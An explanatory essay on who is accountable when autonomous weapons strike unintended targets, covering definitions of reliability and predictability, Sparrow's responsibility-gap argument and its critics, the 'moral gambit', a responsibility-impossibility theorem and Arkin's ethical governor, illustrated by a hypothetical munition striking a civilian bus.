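# Autonomous weapons that act unpredictably: who is accountable, and can better engineering settle the question?

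## What autonomous weapons are, and what reliability and accountability mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator. The person who launches it chooses roughly where and when it will operate and what kind of object it will search for. Its sensors and software determine the rest, including which particular vehicle or person it strikes and when. Such a weapon may strike something its users never meant it to, and it may then be unclear who is accountable for the harm. Some writers regard this as a technical problem that better machines will reduce to an acceptable level. Others hold that responsibility is a separate question that no improvement in the machine can settle.

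Definitions of this sort have been in official use since at least 2012, when a Pentagon directive, quoted in Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), described weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN body in Geneva that drafted elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other pieces of technology "operating together", which can identify a target, select it and attack it with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts had set a stricter test, requiring the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026),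 a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the devices that spot a target, check it and fire may differ from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to settle in advance which of them make up "the weapon". This complicates accountability, because each device may have its own maker and operator.

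The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, makes explicit that a weapon can still count as autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of its target. For example, an operator can tell a munition to look for tanks without choosing the particular tank it attacks.

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A loitering munition is a weapon that flies over an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in the attack. The Israeli Harpy, for example, homes in on radar emissions, which is a fairly simple task. Other systems use machine learning, in which software extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

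With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a person in a control room watches the video and decides on each strike. The two definitions are clearly different, but outsiders often cannot tell which kind of weapon is being used in the field. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) described the AI-assisted weapons in use in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) referred to growing reports that armed forces already deploy autonomous ones. Both may be right about different weapons. A News noted after the Geneva conference of November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far a human took part in a given attack.

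A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions which a human must then approve. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) gives the example of Habsora, "the Gospel", which Israel's armed forces used to identify targets in Gaza. Israeli officials credited it with raising the number of sites they could target there above the earlier 50 a year. Because a human approves each strike, such software is not by itself an autonomous weapon. On a literal reading of the Geneva wording, though, it might count as a component of one if its output feeds a weapon that does the rest. Human approval can also become a weak check because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer who approves every proposal within seconds adds little to what the software has already determined.

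Autonomy therefore comes in degrees. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of research at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) described autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals. They distinguished it from intelligence, which is the ability to work out the best way of achieving those goals. They added that people choose to grant machines autonomy, and that it does not arise simply because machines become more capable.

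### Reliability, accuracy, predictability and explainability

Discussions of military AI often conflate several properties. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, places reliability, predictability, explainability and two other properties under the heading of transparency. The Geneva text does not help distinguish them, because the negotiators removed the references to reliability, predictability and explainability from the final version, as Human Rights Watch reported.

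Reliability is how often a system performs its intended function under stated conditions. If 970 of 1,000 munitions fly, arm themselves and hit the right type of target in dry weather over open ground, their reliability is 97 per cent under those conditions. Estimating their reliability in a snowy town would require further trials.

Accuracy is narrower than reliability: it is the share of a system's outputs that are correct, such as the share of vehicles that the software labels correctly. A munition can label everything correctly and still miss because a fin jams. An average can also hide consistent errors on one type of vehicle. If one in a hundred vehicles in a trial is a bus, software that mistakes every bus for a tank and gets everything else right still scores 99 per cent.

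Predictability is how well a given person can say in advance what a system will do in a given situation. The developer who trained the software and the soldier who received it last week will not predict its behaviour equally well. Spazian and colleagues concluded that predictability changes and cannot be measured on one universal scale, because it depends on the user's capacity to understand the system and on the surroundings where it operates. Speakers on a podcast by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, said that users who do not understand a system well enough lose the ability to predict it, and therefore lose meaningful control.

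A weapon can become less predictable as it becomes more accurate, as Wendell Wallach pointed out in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Software that uses more cues and has more options may get more cases right, while its users find it harder to predict what it will do in the next one. Conversely, a crude weapon that attacks anything with a hot engine is inaccurate but entirely predictable to someone who knows the rule.

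Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a particular output. It usually matters after an event, whereas predictability matters beforehand. Machine learning makes outputs hard to explain. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that the programmer of such a system often does not know which patterns in the data it has used, so the system is opaque to experts as well as to the people it affects. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the legal question of whether a process can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets if nobody can explain its outcome. An explanation can also come too late to help with prediction. For example, investigators may learn from a flight log exactly why a munition dived, even though no one could have predicted the dive.

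In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) distinguished two senses of unpredictability. One, technical unpredictability, concerns the gap between a system's performance in testing and its performance in use. This gap can arise, for instance, when the system's training data was incomplete or did not resemble the place where the army later sent it. Spazian and colleagues described another cause, feedback loops within a complex system or between members of a swarm that produce effects no designer intended.

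Operational unpredictability remains even when the weapon works as designed. Users of an autonomous weapon do not fully know the situation they send it into, so they cannot foresee its individual actions, even if they understand its mechanism perfectly. In the simplest case, a soldier who buries a landmine understands how it works but does not know who will step on it. Users can reduce operational unpredictability by restricting the area, the duration and the types of target, but some will remain because the weapon's purpose is to find targets that its users have not yet found.

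Both senses bear on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. It forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that a seriously unreliable or unpredictable weapon conflicts with this rule because it is hard to see how anyone could direct it adequately.

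### Moral responsibility, legal liability and accountability

A person is morally responsible for a harm if they deserve blame for it. Philosophers usually require that the person had some control over what happened, and either knew the relevant facts or could have avoided being ignorant of them. A person, company or state is legally liable if a law imposes punishment or a duty to pay. Often only one of the two applies. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product though nobody there was careless, and a soldier may deserve severe blame for an act that no court has the power to try. Legal liability can also be hard to enforce. Müller's list of what a claimant must do in a data protection case fits weapons well enough: identify the responsible legal entity, prove the act, perhaps prove intent, find a competent court and get it to enforce its decision.

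Accountability is the duty to explain an act, submit it to judgement and bear the consequences. It overlaps with blame and liability but also requires an explanation, which opaque software can make hard to give. Spazian and colleagues noted that to judge the user of an autonomous weapon after an attack, investigators need to understand why the system behaved as it did, and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm.

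An accountability gap exists when a wrongful harm has occurred and no one can fairly or legally be made to answer for it. The harm must be wrongful because humanitarian law does not treat every civilian death as a violation. Fairness matters too, because a state could close the gap in law by making the commander answer for everything an autonomous weapon does, and people could still object that the commander had no means of preventing it.

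Several people may share accountability for what an autonomous weapon does. Spazian and colleagues reported broad agreement that an operator who delegates an action to a machine keeps responsibility for it. They also found that the causal link between the order and the effect weakens when the machine makes many complex "decisions" in between. The duty to prevent unintended consequences, they found, does not necessarily rest with any single actor. Developers, buyers, legal reviewers and commanders all make choices long before a launch.

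### The bus example

Suppose an army expects enemy armoured vehicles on a stretch of road. A commander approves an attack, and an operator launches an autonomous loitering munition set to search for armoured vehicles for half an hour. After twenty minutes it dives on a civilian bus and kills the passengers. Nobody in the chain of command intended or foresaw this. At least four different sequences of events could have led to the strike.

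A component may have broken. Perhaps a seal on the infrared camera leaked, the lens fogged, and the software received a useless picture. Armies know this kind of failure from shells that fall short, and investigators would check the maintenance records and the factory.

Another possibility is that the camera worked and the weather and road resembled those of the trials, but the software labelled the bus as an armoured personnel carrier. This is a misclassification within tested conditions. Suppose the developers knew from the trials that the software makes this mistake with one bus in 500, and the army accepted that figure when it bought the weapon. Then the munition performed as expected from its test record. Its users could foresee the error rate, but not that the software would mislabel this particular bus.

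It may instead have met an unforeseen situation. The bus company had bolted steel plates over the windows to protect against shell fragments, and no such bus had appeared in the training data or the trials. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that systems can misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. When UNIDIR presented its 2021 report on such failures, it called them "known unknowns" because they are inevitable but impossible to anticipate individually. Spazian and colleagues noted that it may not be possible to hold people responsible for a fault they could not specifically have anticipated, yet everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a reason to expect harm.

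Finally, the munition may have worked as designed in the wrong place. Its designers built it to attack any heavy vehicle with a large, hot engine, and intended it for areas that civilians had left. The commander sent it to a road with a bus service, where it detected such a vehicle and attacked. An engineer who examined the weapon would find nothing to repair, so investigators would turn to the manual, the training and what the commander knew about the road.

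If the software keeps no usable record of how it classified the bus, investigators may be unable to tell whether the error was one that the trials had already measured or one that nobody had imagined.

### The engineering argument and its denial

The engineering argument is that unpredictability is a technical fault, that further development can reduce it to an acceptable level, and that doing so removes or greatly shrinks the accountability problem. Its supporters note that every weapon fails at some rate. They argue that better sensors, more varied training data and harder trials lower that rate, and that clear instructions keep the weapon out of places it wasn't designed for. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon with a known, low error rate knows the risk and can be held responsible for taking it, much as with artillery. The remaining accidents are few, and armies already have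 procedures for investigating them. Some supporters also hope that autonomous weapons could make warfare more humane, as Altmann and Sauer record.

Critics of the argument that better engineering can settle accountability hold that making a weapon err less often does not determine who is responsible when it does err. If a munition strikes a bus once in a million launches, the passengers' families can still ask who must explain the deaths and bear the consequences. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this position when he argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. Critics can also point out that even a flawless machine would remain operationally unpredictable, and that a munition could kill the passengers while working as designed.

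## The philosophical argument that unpredictable weapons leave nobody responsible

Philosophers usually understand moral responsibility as having a control condition and a knowledge condition. A driver who never checks her mirror is not excused by the fact that she didn't see the cyclist, because she could have looked. Both conditions come in degrees, and someone who falls a little short usually deserves less blame rather than none.

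A weapon that selects its own targets puts both conditions in doubt. In the bus example, the operator launched the munition twenty minutes before it dived. Suppose she could not call it back. Neither she nor the commander knew it would pick the bus. If a programmer had secretly set it to target buses, or the commander had ignored a warning about the camera, it would be clear whom to blame. The philosophical argument concerns the remaining cases, in which the passengers died even though everyone took reasonable care and meant civilians no harm.

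Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. By his definition, quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025), the usual ways of assigning responsibility offend people's sense of justice because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do and under what conditions. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else, and the owner is responsible for using it outside those conditions. This division does not work for a learning machine, which keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory, so the manufacturer can no longer fully specify its behaviour and the owner cannot look it up in the manual.

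Matthias's argument applies most directly to a munition that keeps learning in the field. If the army freezes the software before launch, its rules stop changing and engineers can test the version that will fly. Part of the problem remains, because even the developers may not understand how the software works. But they then mainly lack knowledge, and trials can supply some of it.

### Sparrow's argument, step by step

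Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The machine has reasons for the attack, but none that could justify it. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow's argument starts from the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths that occur in it. He argues that respect for the people killed, including enemy soldiers, requires this, because killing them without anyone taking responsibility treats their lives as worth too little. He then considers each party that might be held responsible.

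A careless programmer would deserve blame. But even if she did her work well and told the army about the system's limits, a system that is autonomous in Sparrow's sense can do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming them for its acts to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a more plausible person to hold responsible, because armies already expect commanders to take responsibility for the weapons they order into use, including shells that miss their targets. Sparrow objects that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the commander's order determines who dies. At some point, he thinks, she would be taking the blame for a choice she did not make.

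The only remaining candidate for blame is the machine. An army can scrap a munition or rewrite its code, but this is repair rather than punishment, because the munition cannot suffer or understand that anyone is blaming it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the whole problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest statement. Sparrow concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for deaths such a weapon causes, and that deploying it is therefore unethical.

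A popular essay, *If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?*, introduces the argument through Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle decides whom to shoot, and the officer who armed him cannot fully foresee or control that decision, yet the child understands too little to carry full blame. He is neither a tool, whose user is responsible for what it does, nor a fully responsible person, so those two categories don't cover everyone who pulls a trigger. If a human being can fall between them, perhaps a machine can too.

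The comparison also poses a problem for Sparrow's argument. Most people blame the adults who recruited and armed child soldiers for what the children do, rather than concluding that nobody is responsible. They judge those adults more harshly because the children cannot answer for themselves. Sparrow's defenders can reply that the adults are guilty of arming children, which is a different wrong from each killing that follows, though this distinction may matter little to the victims' families.

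### Unpredictability and the machine's own choice

Sparrow argues that neither the programmer nor the commander is responsible, because they could not foresee what the weapon would do and because the weapon, rather than either of them, chose the target. Most discussions treat these two reasons as one, but one can be true without the other.

Unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. Suppose a soldier lays a mine with a randomizer that determines whether it explodes when someone steps on it. Nobody can predict whether it will kill the next person on the path, but the mine makes no choice, and the soldier is plainly responsible if it does kill someone. Nor does predictability alone turn one person's act into another's. Suppose a captain knows her sergeant so well that she can be sure he will shoot a prisoner if she leaves the two alone. If she leaves and he shoots, the killing is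 still his own act, whatever blame the captain deserves for leaving.

Engineering can address only the premise about unpredictability. Trials, better sensors and clearer instructions can help a commander predict what a munition will do, but they don't affect whether it is an agent that makes its own choices. A reliable sergeant is still a person, and a machine that really was an agent would likewise remain one if its makers made its behaviour perfectly regular.

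Critics of the engineering argument might therefore prefer to rely on the premise about the machine's own choice. But the munition in the bus example is a poor candidate for a weapon that really chooses. It compares an image with patterns in its software and dives when they match, and it has nothing like the reasons of Sparrow's imagined aircraft. For weapons of this kind, the argument depends mostly on unpredictability. The coin-tossing mine is a problem for that argument, because the soldier who laid it knew that he could not foresee the result, and this makes his conduct worse.

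### The commander who knowingly takes the risk

Calderonio builds a reply on this point by imagining a fully automatic car factory that runs only when a person presses a start button. Normally it builds the car in the blueprint. One day a part is missing, and instead of halting, the robots adapt other parts and produce a car that nobody designed. Calderonio argues that the robots decided nothing, because they were carrying out a program that allowed for adaptation and would have stood idle if nobody had pressed the button. Once started, the factory can only finish the car or fail, whereas a person woken by an alarm clock can stay in bed. In his view, even a factory programmed to refuse orders at random would not be deciding anything, because the refusals would still carry out the programmer's will.

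If this is right, the premise about the machine's own choice is false for every system that works this way. Calderonio also rejects the comparison with grown-up children, because a machine needs a human input for each run and so never leaves its users' care in the relevant sense. He then applies the reasoning to Sparrow's commander. She could have chosen not to activate the weapon, and she knew that an autonomous system can make errors, so some error was foreseeable. Since her decision to activate it was also the last relevant human act before the harm, others may blame her for the harm.

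This works well if the munition mislabels one bus in 500 and the commander knew that rate when she approved the attack. It also gives the right answer when she sends a working munition to a road with a bus service, but there she is at fault because she knew about the buses or failed to check, and she would be at fault even with a much simpler weapon.

The case of the fogged camera is harder for Calderonio's argument. Here too the commander pressed a button, and the passengers would have lived if she hadn't, but few people would blame her for a leaking seal that the maintenance crew had no reason to suspect. Pressing the button makes her a cause of the deaths, but whether she deserves blame depends on how large a risk she took, what she knew about it and what she hoped to gain.

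In the case of the steel-plated bus, she knew only in general terms that the munition might meet something strange. No trial had shown how often this would happen or what the munition would then do. Calderonio concedes that when the factory improvises, it may be too much to hold the person who started it responsible for the whole outcome. He says his argument may narrow the responsibility gap without entirely closing it.

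It is more sensible to hold responsible whoever had both the knowledge to judge the risk and the authority to call off the attack than whoever pressed the start button. In the bus example, the commander approved the attack and the operator launched the munition. The operator acted last, but she probably had the least information and the least freedom to refuse. An army that always blamed the person who pressed the button would blame its most junior people.

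The reply therefore shows that unpredictability does not always excuse the commander. But it makes her responsible for taking a risk, which is less serious than being responsible for the deaths as if she had aimed at the bus. Blame for a risk depends on whether the risk was reasonable, so the lower the weapon's error rate, the less she is to blame if it does hit a bus.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

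An army could find a volunteer to take responsibility before a weapon causes harm, instead of looking for a responsible person afterwards. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility, where a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a more demanding version in 2022, the "moral gambit", which Chomanski (2023) sets out and criticises in *A Moral Bind?*. In this version, people who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon know that it may act in ways nobody predicted, go ahead hoping that it will not, and agree beforehand to bear responsibility if it does.

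They must agree as individuals, not merely because responsibility comes with their rank. The agreement must be informed and voluntary, so a general cannot order a lieutenant to make it. Taddeo and Blanchard want the armed forces to buy systems whose workings people can interpret, assess how predictable they are, justify each use by weighing its risks against its benefits, and set up audits and procedures for correcting mistakes.

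They allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because a person who takes the gamble with a lethal weapon is risking other people's lives. The proposal therefore does not cover the bus example, since a munition sent against crewed armoured vehicles is a lethal weapon. It might cover a munition that was meant for unstaffed radar equipment but killed the bus passengers by mistake, provided the army had first reduced the risk of such deaths as far as it could.

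Suppose an army dropped this restriction, and the commander signed before the munition struck the steel-plated bus. The families would have a named person accountable for the deaths, which is worth having, but she would not necessarily deserve blame. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, even if she has not been dishonest herself. Similarly, a signature can give a careful officer a duty to answer for the deaths without making her culpable. Her signature is also weak consent if refusing to sign would end her career.

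Chomanski focuses instead on whether armed forces would keep to the bargain. He imagines an officer, Jay, who takes the gambit and loses. Chomanski argues that for Jay's responsibility to mean anything, he should normally face some legal, professional or reputational penalty. Armed forces seldom impose one. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon first called the strike necessary and later admitted it was a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of law, two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary agreed.

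Chomanski attributes the outcome to the incentives of the people involved. Citing a 2014 Amnesty International report, he notes that American military justice relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and that commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even though their own judgement may be in question. Voters and elected officials know little about foreign operations, and few reporters cover the Pentagon full time. An officer who expects no consequences has no reason to hesitate before signing, and might then use autonomous weapons too readily, which is the opposite of what the gambit was meant to achieve.

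The Kabul case is good evidence about how one military treats a fatal mistake, but it offers little evidence about autonomy, because people chose that target. It may even suggest that the accountability gap people fear from machines already exists without them. If so, the gap didn't come from unreliable machines, and improving them won't close it.

Chomanski adds that the gambit could also fail by making officers too cautious. He compares armed forces with the US Food and Drug Administration, which, critics say, takes more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a useful one. In the early 1980s, its reviewers were ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, fearing how such a quick approval would look if something went wrong.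 An officer who must answer personally for everything unexpected a weapon does might likewise leave it in storage when it could have saved lives.

The comparison is only suggestive, because armies exist partly to take risks that a drug regulator would not. Chomanski grants this, but offers UN peacekeepers as an example of military caution, since they rarely use force to protect civilians even where their mandate allows it. He wants to keep the gambit, but argues that any scheme for assigning responsibility changes how often armed forces use a weapon when they shouldn't and how often they hold back when they should act.

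### Responsibility shared by groups

Sparrow looked for one responsible individual, but no single person produces a strike. Perhaps the army as a whole is responsible, or the army together with its suppliers.

The responsibility gap differs from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of finding the culprit in a large organisation. In that problem, there is still a group to hold responsible, even when it would be unfair to single out a member. The responsibility gap is supposed to be worse because there is nobody at all to hold responsible.

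Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and controls which one it takes. An army that buys a munition known to mislabel one bus in 500 seems to meet these conditions, because it had the trial results and procedures for weighing them, and could have refused the purchase. The wider network of camera makers, software contractors and people who labelled training images probably does not, because it never made a decision together and many of its members knew nothing of the others. The steel-plated bus is again a harder case, but an army can do more than any one officer to find out what kinds of vehicle use the roads where it fights, so its ignorance is less excusable.

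Luciano Floridi goes further and holds everyone whose actions helped cause a harm responsible for it, even if nobody was careless or meant it to happen. He intends this to make the whole network more careful, not to punish anyone. The approach has considerable merit as a way of preventing the next strike, but the bus passengers' families would learn only that many people were responsible and that none of them did anything wrong.

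Sven Nyholm takes a third approach, treating the machine as a junior partner under human supervision, like a small child who gardens at a parent's suggestion while the parent watches. The humans who start and oversee the work remain responsible for it. This approach suits a munition whose operator follows its video and can abort the dive, but it poorly suits the munition in the bus example, which flew unsupervised for twenty minutes.

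Holding the army responsible is the most convincing of these replies, at least where the army knew the risk and accepted it. But individuals may then escape responsibility, because the army can apologise and pay compensation while every officer who took part keeps their post.

### Gaps that may be tolerable

Some philosophers accept that occasionally nobody is to blame, and they don't find this very troubling. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare a weapon with a bridge. Society decides how much the bridge must withstand. If it falls in an ordinary storm, an engineer, contractor or inspector has failed, but if it falls in a storm so rare that protecting against it would have cost too much, the deaths may be nobody's fault. By the same reasoning, if the munition met a proper standard and everyone used it as instructed, the strike on the steel-plated bus was an accident.

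This is plausible for a bridge partly because the people who cross it also benefit from it and can help decide how strong it should be. The bus passengers had no say in the army's error rate and gained nothing from the munition. They could reasonably reject even a strict standard that the army chose for them.

John Danaher accepts that the gap is real. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, credit him with identifying a "retribution gap" in criminal law, where people want to punish someone after a serious harm but there may be no suitable person to punish. He has also argued that such gaps can be tolerable when a machine takes over a tragic choice, where every option is wrong and a human would carry the guilt of choosing. The bus strike was not such a choice, because nobody was weighing the passengers' lives against anything.

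Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a genuine problem, and Tibebu and Shemtaga place him among those who expect existing institutions to handle the uncertainty. An inquiry, an apology and compensation might give the families much of what they need. But the Kabul strike raises the question of whether armed forces reliably provide these things to civilians on the other side.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

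The main purpose of Tibebu and Shemtaga's paper is to prove mathematically that, in some systems of humans and machines, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They model people and machines as agents that influence one another and jointly produce outcomes. Responsibility for each type of outcome comes in shares, and an acceptable division must satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: an agent bears a share only if its action affected the outcome.
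- Foreseeability: an agent's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could predict the outcome, given its own action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share is larger than some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem requires a feedback loop in which at least one human and one machine affect each other. It also makes three assumptions. The first is that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would approve and what the machine does on its own. The second is that an agent can predict an outcome to some degree if and only if the agent also affects that outcome. The third is that the influences around the loop die down until the system settles into a single stable state.

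The paper then gives each machine an autonomy score between 0 and 1, by multiplying how often it acts outside human approval by how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. L is the lowest score in the loop, and n is the number of agents in it, counting both humans and machines. The paper argues that for some outcomes, which only the agents in the loop can affect, no agent can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − L. By the foreseeability axiom, no agent's share can then exceed 1 − L, so the shares add up to at most n × (1 − L). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if L is greater than 1 − 1/n.

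In a loop of three agents, the threshold is about 0.67. If L is 0.7, each agent can carry at most 0.3, so together they carry at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In the paper's run of the model on 3,000 computer-generated systems, the threshold fell exactly where the theorem predicted. The paper acknowledges that this checks the consistency of the mathematics and does not test any real organisation.

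The argument depends heavily on the foreseeability axiom, which is hard to accept as a rule about blame. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins it, points it at a stranger and fires. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the axiom caps his share of responsibility at one sixth and assigns the rest to no one. Most people would hold him wholly responsible. The authors draw the axiom partly from theories of compensation in which liability rises with the probability of having caused a harm, which is a reasonable way to divide the cost of compensation.

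Completeness is doubtful too, because sharing blame among more people doesn't necessarily reduce how much each person bears. If two people together push a third off a cliff, each can be fully to blame. The model also lets machines hold shares of responsibility, which Sparrow ruled out at the start, so an "acceptable" division might assign most of it to the munition.

A chain of command fits the theorem's conditions poorly. In the bus example, the commander approves, the operator launches and the munition dives, so influence runs in one direction. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that accountability is always possible in one-way structures, however autonomous the machine. That claim is shaky, because their method of dividing responsibility works only if the agents' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. If the commander, the operator and the munition each put the chance of hitting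 a bus at one in 500, their shares of responsibility can total at most three in 500, even though there is no feedback loop.

Loops do occur in military systems. An officer might approve or reject targets proposed by a decision-support system, while the software learns from her answers and its new proposals gradually change what she considers a normal target. With two agents, the threshold is 0.5. The software would pass it only if it often acted without her approval on beliefs she did not share, which is unlikely if she actually examines each proposal. The assumption of a stable state also fits combat poorly, because an enemy keeps changing what both of them see. Superiors outside the loop can usually affect the result too, for instance by withdrawing the software, so the outcomes the proof depends on may be rare in an army.

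The paper calls the impossibility structural because audits and oversight boards cannot remove it while the machine's autonomy stays the same. But the system may fall back below the threshold if tools help people predict what the machine believes, which lowers its autonomy score, or if a redesign keeps the machine closer to what humans approve. The impossibility also disappears if a group as a whole may bear responsibility. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence than its name suggests that engineering cannot help, and it is almost no evidence of this in the case of the munition that hit the bus.

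## The argument that unpredictability is an engineering problem

Human soldiers are unpredictable too. They get tired, frightened and angry, and nobody can say in advance which of them will fire at the wrong vehicle. Defenders of the engineering argument therefore compare an autonomous munition with the soldiers who would otherwise carry out the attack, not with a machine that never errs. If the munition makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers would, and its makers can keep reducing its errors, its remaining unpredictability looks like an ordinary technical shortcoming.

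### Machines that obey the laws of war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though never perfectly. He gave six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure what it has detected. It may have better sensors than a person, and it can combine information from many sources more quickly. It feels no fear or anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to read new information as confirming what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report any crimes it recorded, which might deter such crimes.

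Arkin relied heavily on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's Office for the human side of the comparison. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

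These disturbing figures mostly concern troops who deal with civilians face to face. Loitering munitions would usually replace pilots or artillery crews, who typically make different mistakes. The survey is therefore better evidence that soldiers behave badly than that these munitions would hit fewer buses.

Arkin's laboratory also built a prototype of what he calls an "ethical governor". It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and can block the attack. One part turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is an enemy convoy" or "the target is close to a hospital". Another part checks those statements against two sets of rules, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission, and the governor blocks any attack that would break one. The obligations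 come from the orders, and the weapon holds fire unless at least one of them calls for the attack.

If the attack passes both checks, the governor estimates the damage. It starts with the most effective weapon on board and searches for the release point that would do the least harm. If the harm would still be too great relative to the target's military importance, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

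The laboratory tested this in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor picked a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

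The prototype shows that engineers can write some legal rules into a weapon in a form that other people can read and check. However, the governor applies those rules to whatever the sensors report, and the laboratory acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption of the work. In the bus example, a governor might help if the lens had fogged, because it blocks attacks when the software's confidence in its identification is too low. It might also help on the road with a bus service, if someone had entered the road as a protected area. It would not help if the software labelled the bus as an armoured vehicle with high confidence, because the governor would then apply the rules for attacking armoured vehicles.

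The design also assumes an answer to who is accountable. Its attack procedure runs only while someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor can check whether someone is recorded as responsible, but it can't determine whether that person deserves blame for what follows. Arkin listed a clear way of assigning responsibility among the unsolved problems.

*Programmed to Obey* (2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could comply strictly with humanitarian law and still be incompatible with the humanitarian ethos behind it. If so, legal compliance is not enough to make a weapon good, and lowering its error rate does not answer the objection.

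### How many failures to tolerate

Arkin wants machines to do better than soldiers, but an army buying munitions also needs to know how good they must be. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, answer by comparing weapons to bridges. Both must meet what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability required of a system. Whoever sets that level has to weigh the cost of a safer design, the value of the system, the harm its failures would do and who would suffer it.

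Once there is a tolerance level, each party has its own duty. Public authorities must set the standard, test the weapon and license it. Engineers must build it to the standard, and commanders must use it only within the stated limits. Anyone who fails in their duty is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does what they should and the weapon still kills civilians at a rate the standard allows, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants, though they do not propose this as the right figure.

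They add a comparison with the malaria drug mefloquine. If the acceptable rate of hallucinations is 1 patient in 1,000, a single case doesn't show whether the drug meets the standard, because that depends on how many others took it and what happened to them. Even if the drug meets the standard, the company knew that it would harm some people, so the company may owe them compensation without being to blame. An army could likewise owe compensation to the families of the bus passengers without being to blame.

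Simpson and Müller also answer the objection that the passengers, unlike people who cross a bridge or take a drug, gain nothing from the risk. The passengers were already living in a war, and the alternative to the munition was an attack by human soldiers, who also kill civilians by mistake. Similarly, villagers below a new dam face the risk that it will burst, but they are better off if floods were more likely to drown them before it was built. On this view, an army may use autonomous weapons only if they put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and the army makes that risk as low as is technologically feasible.

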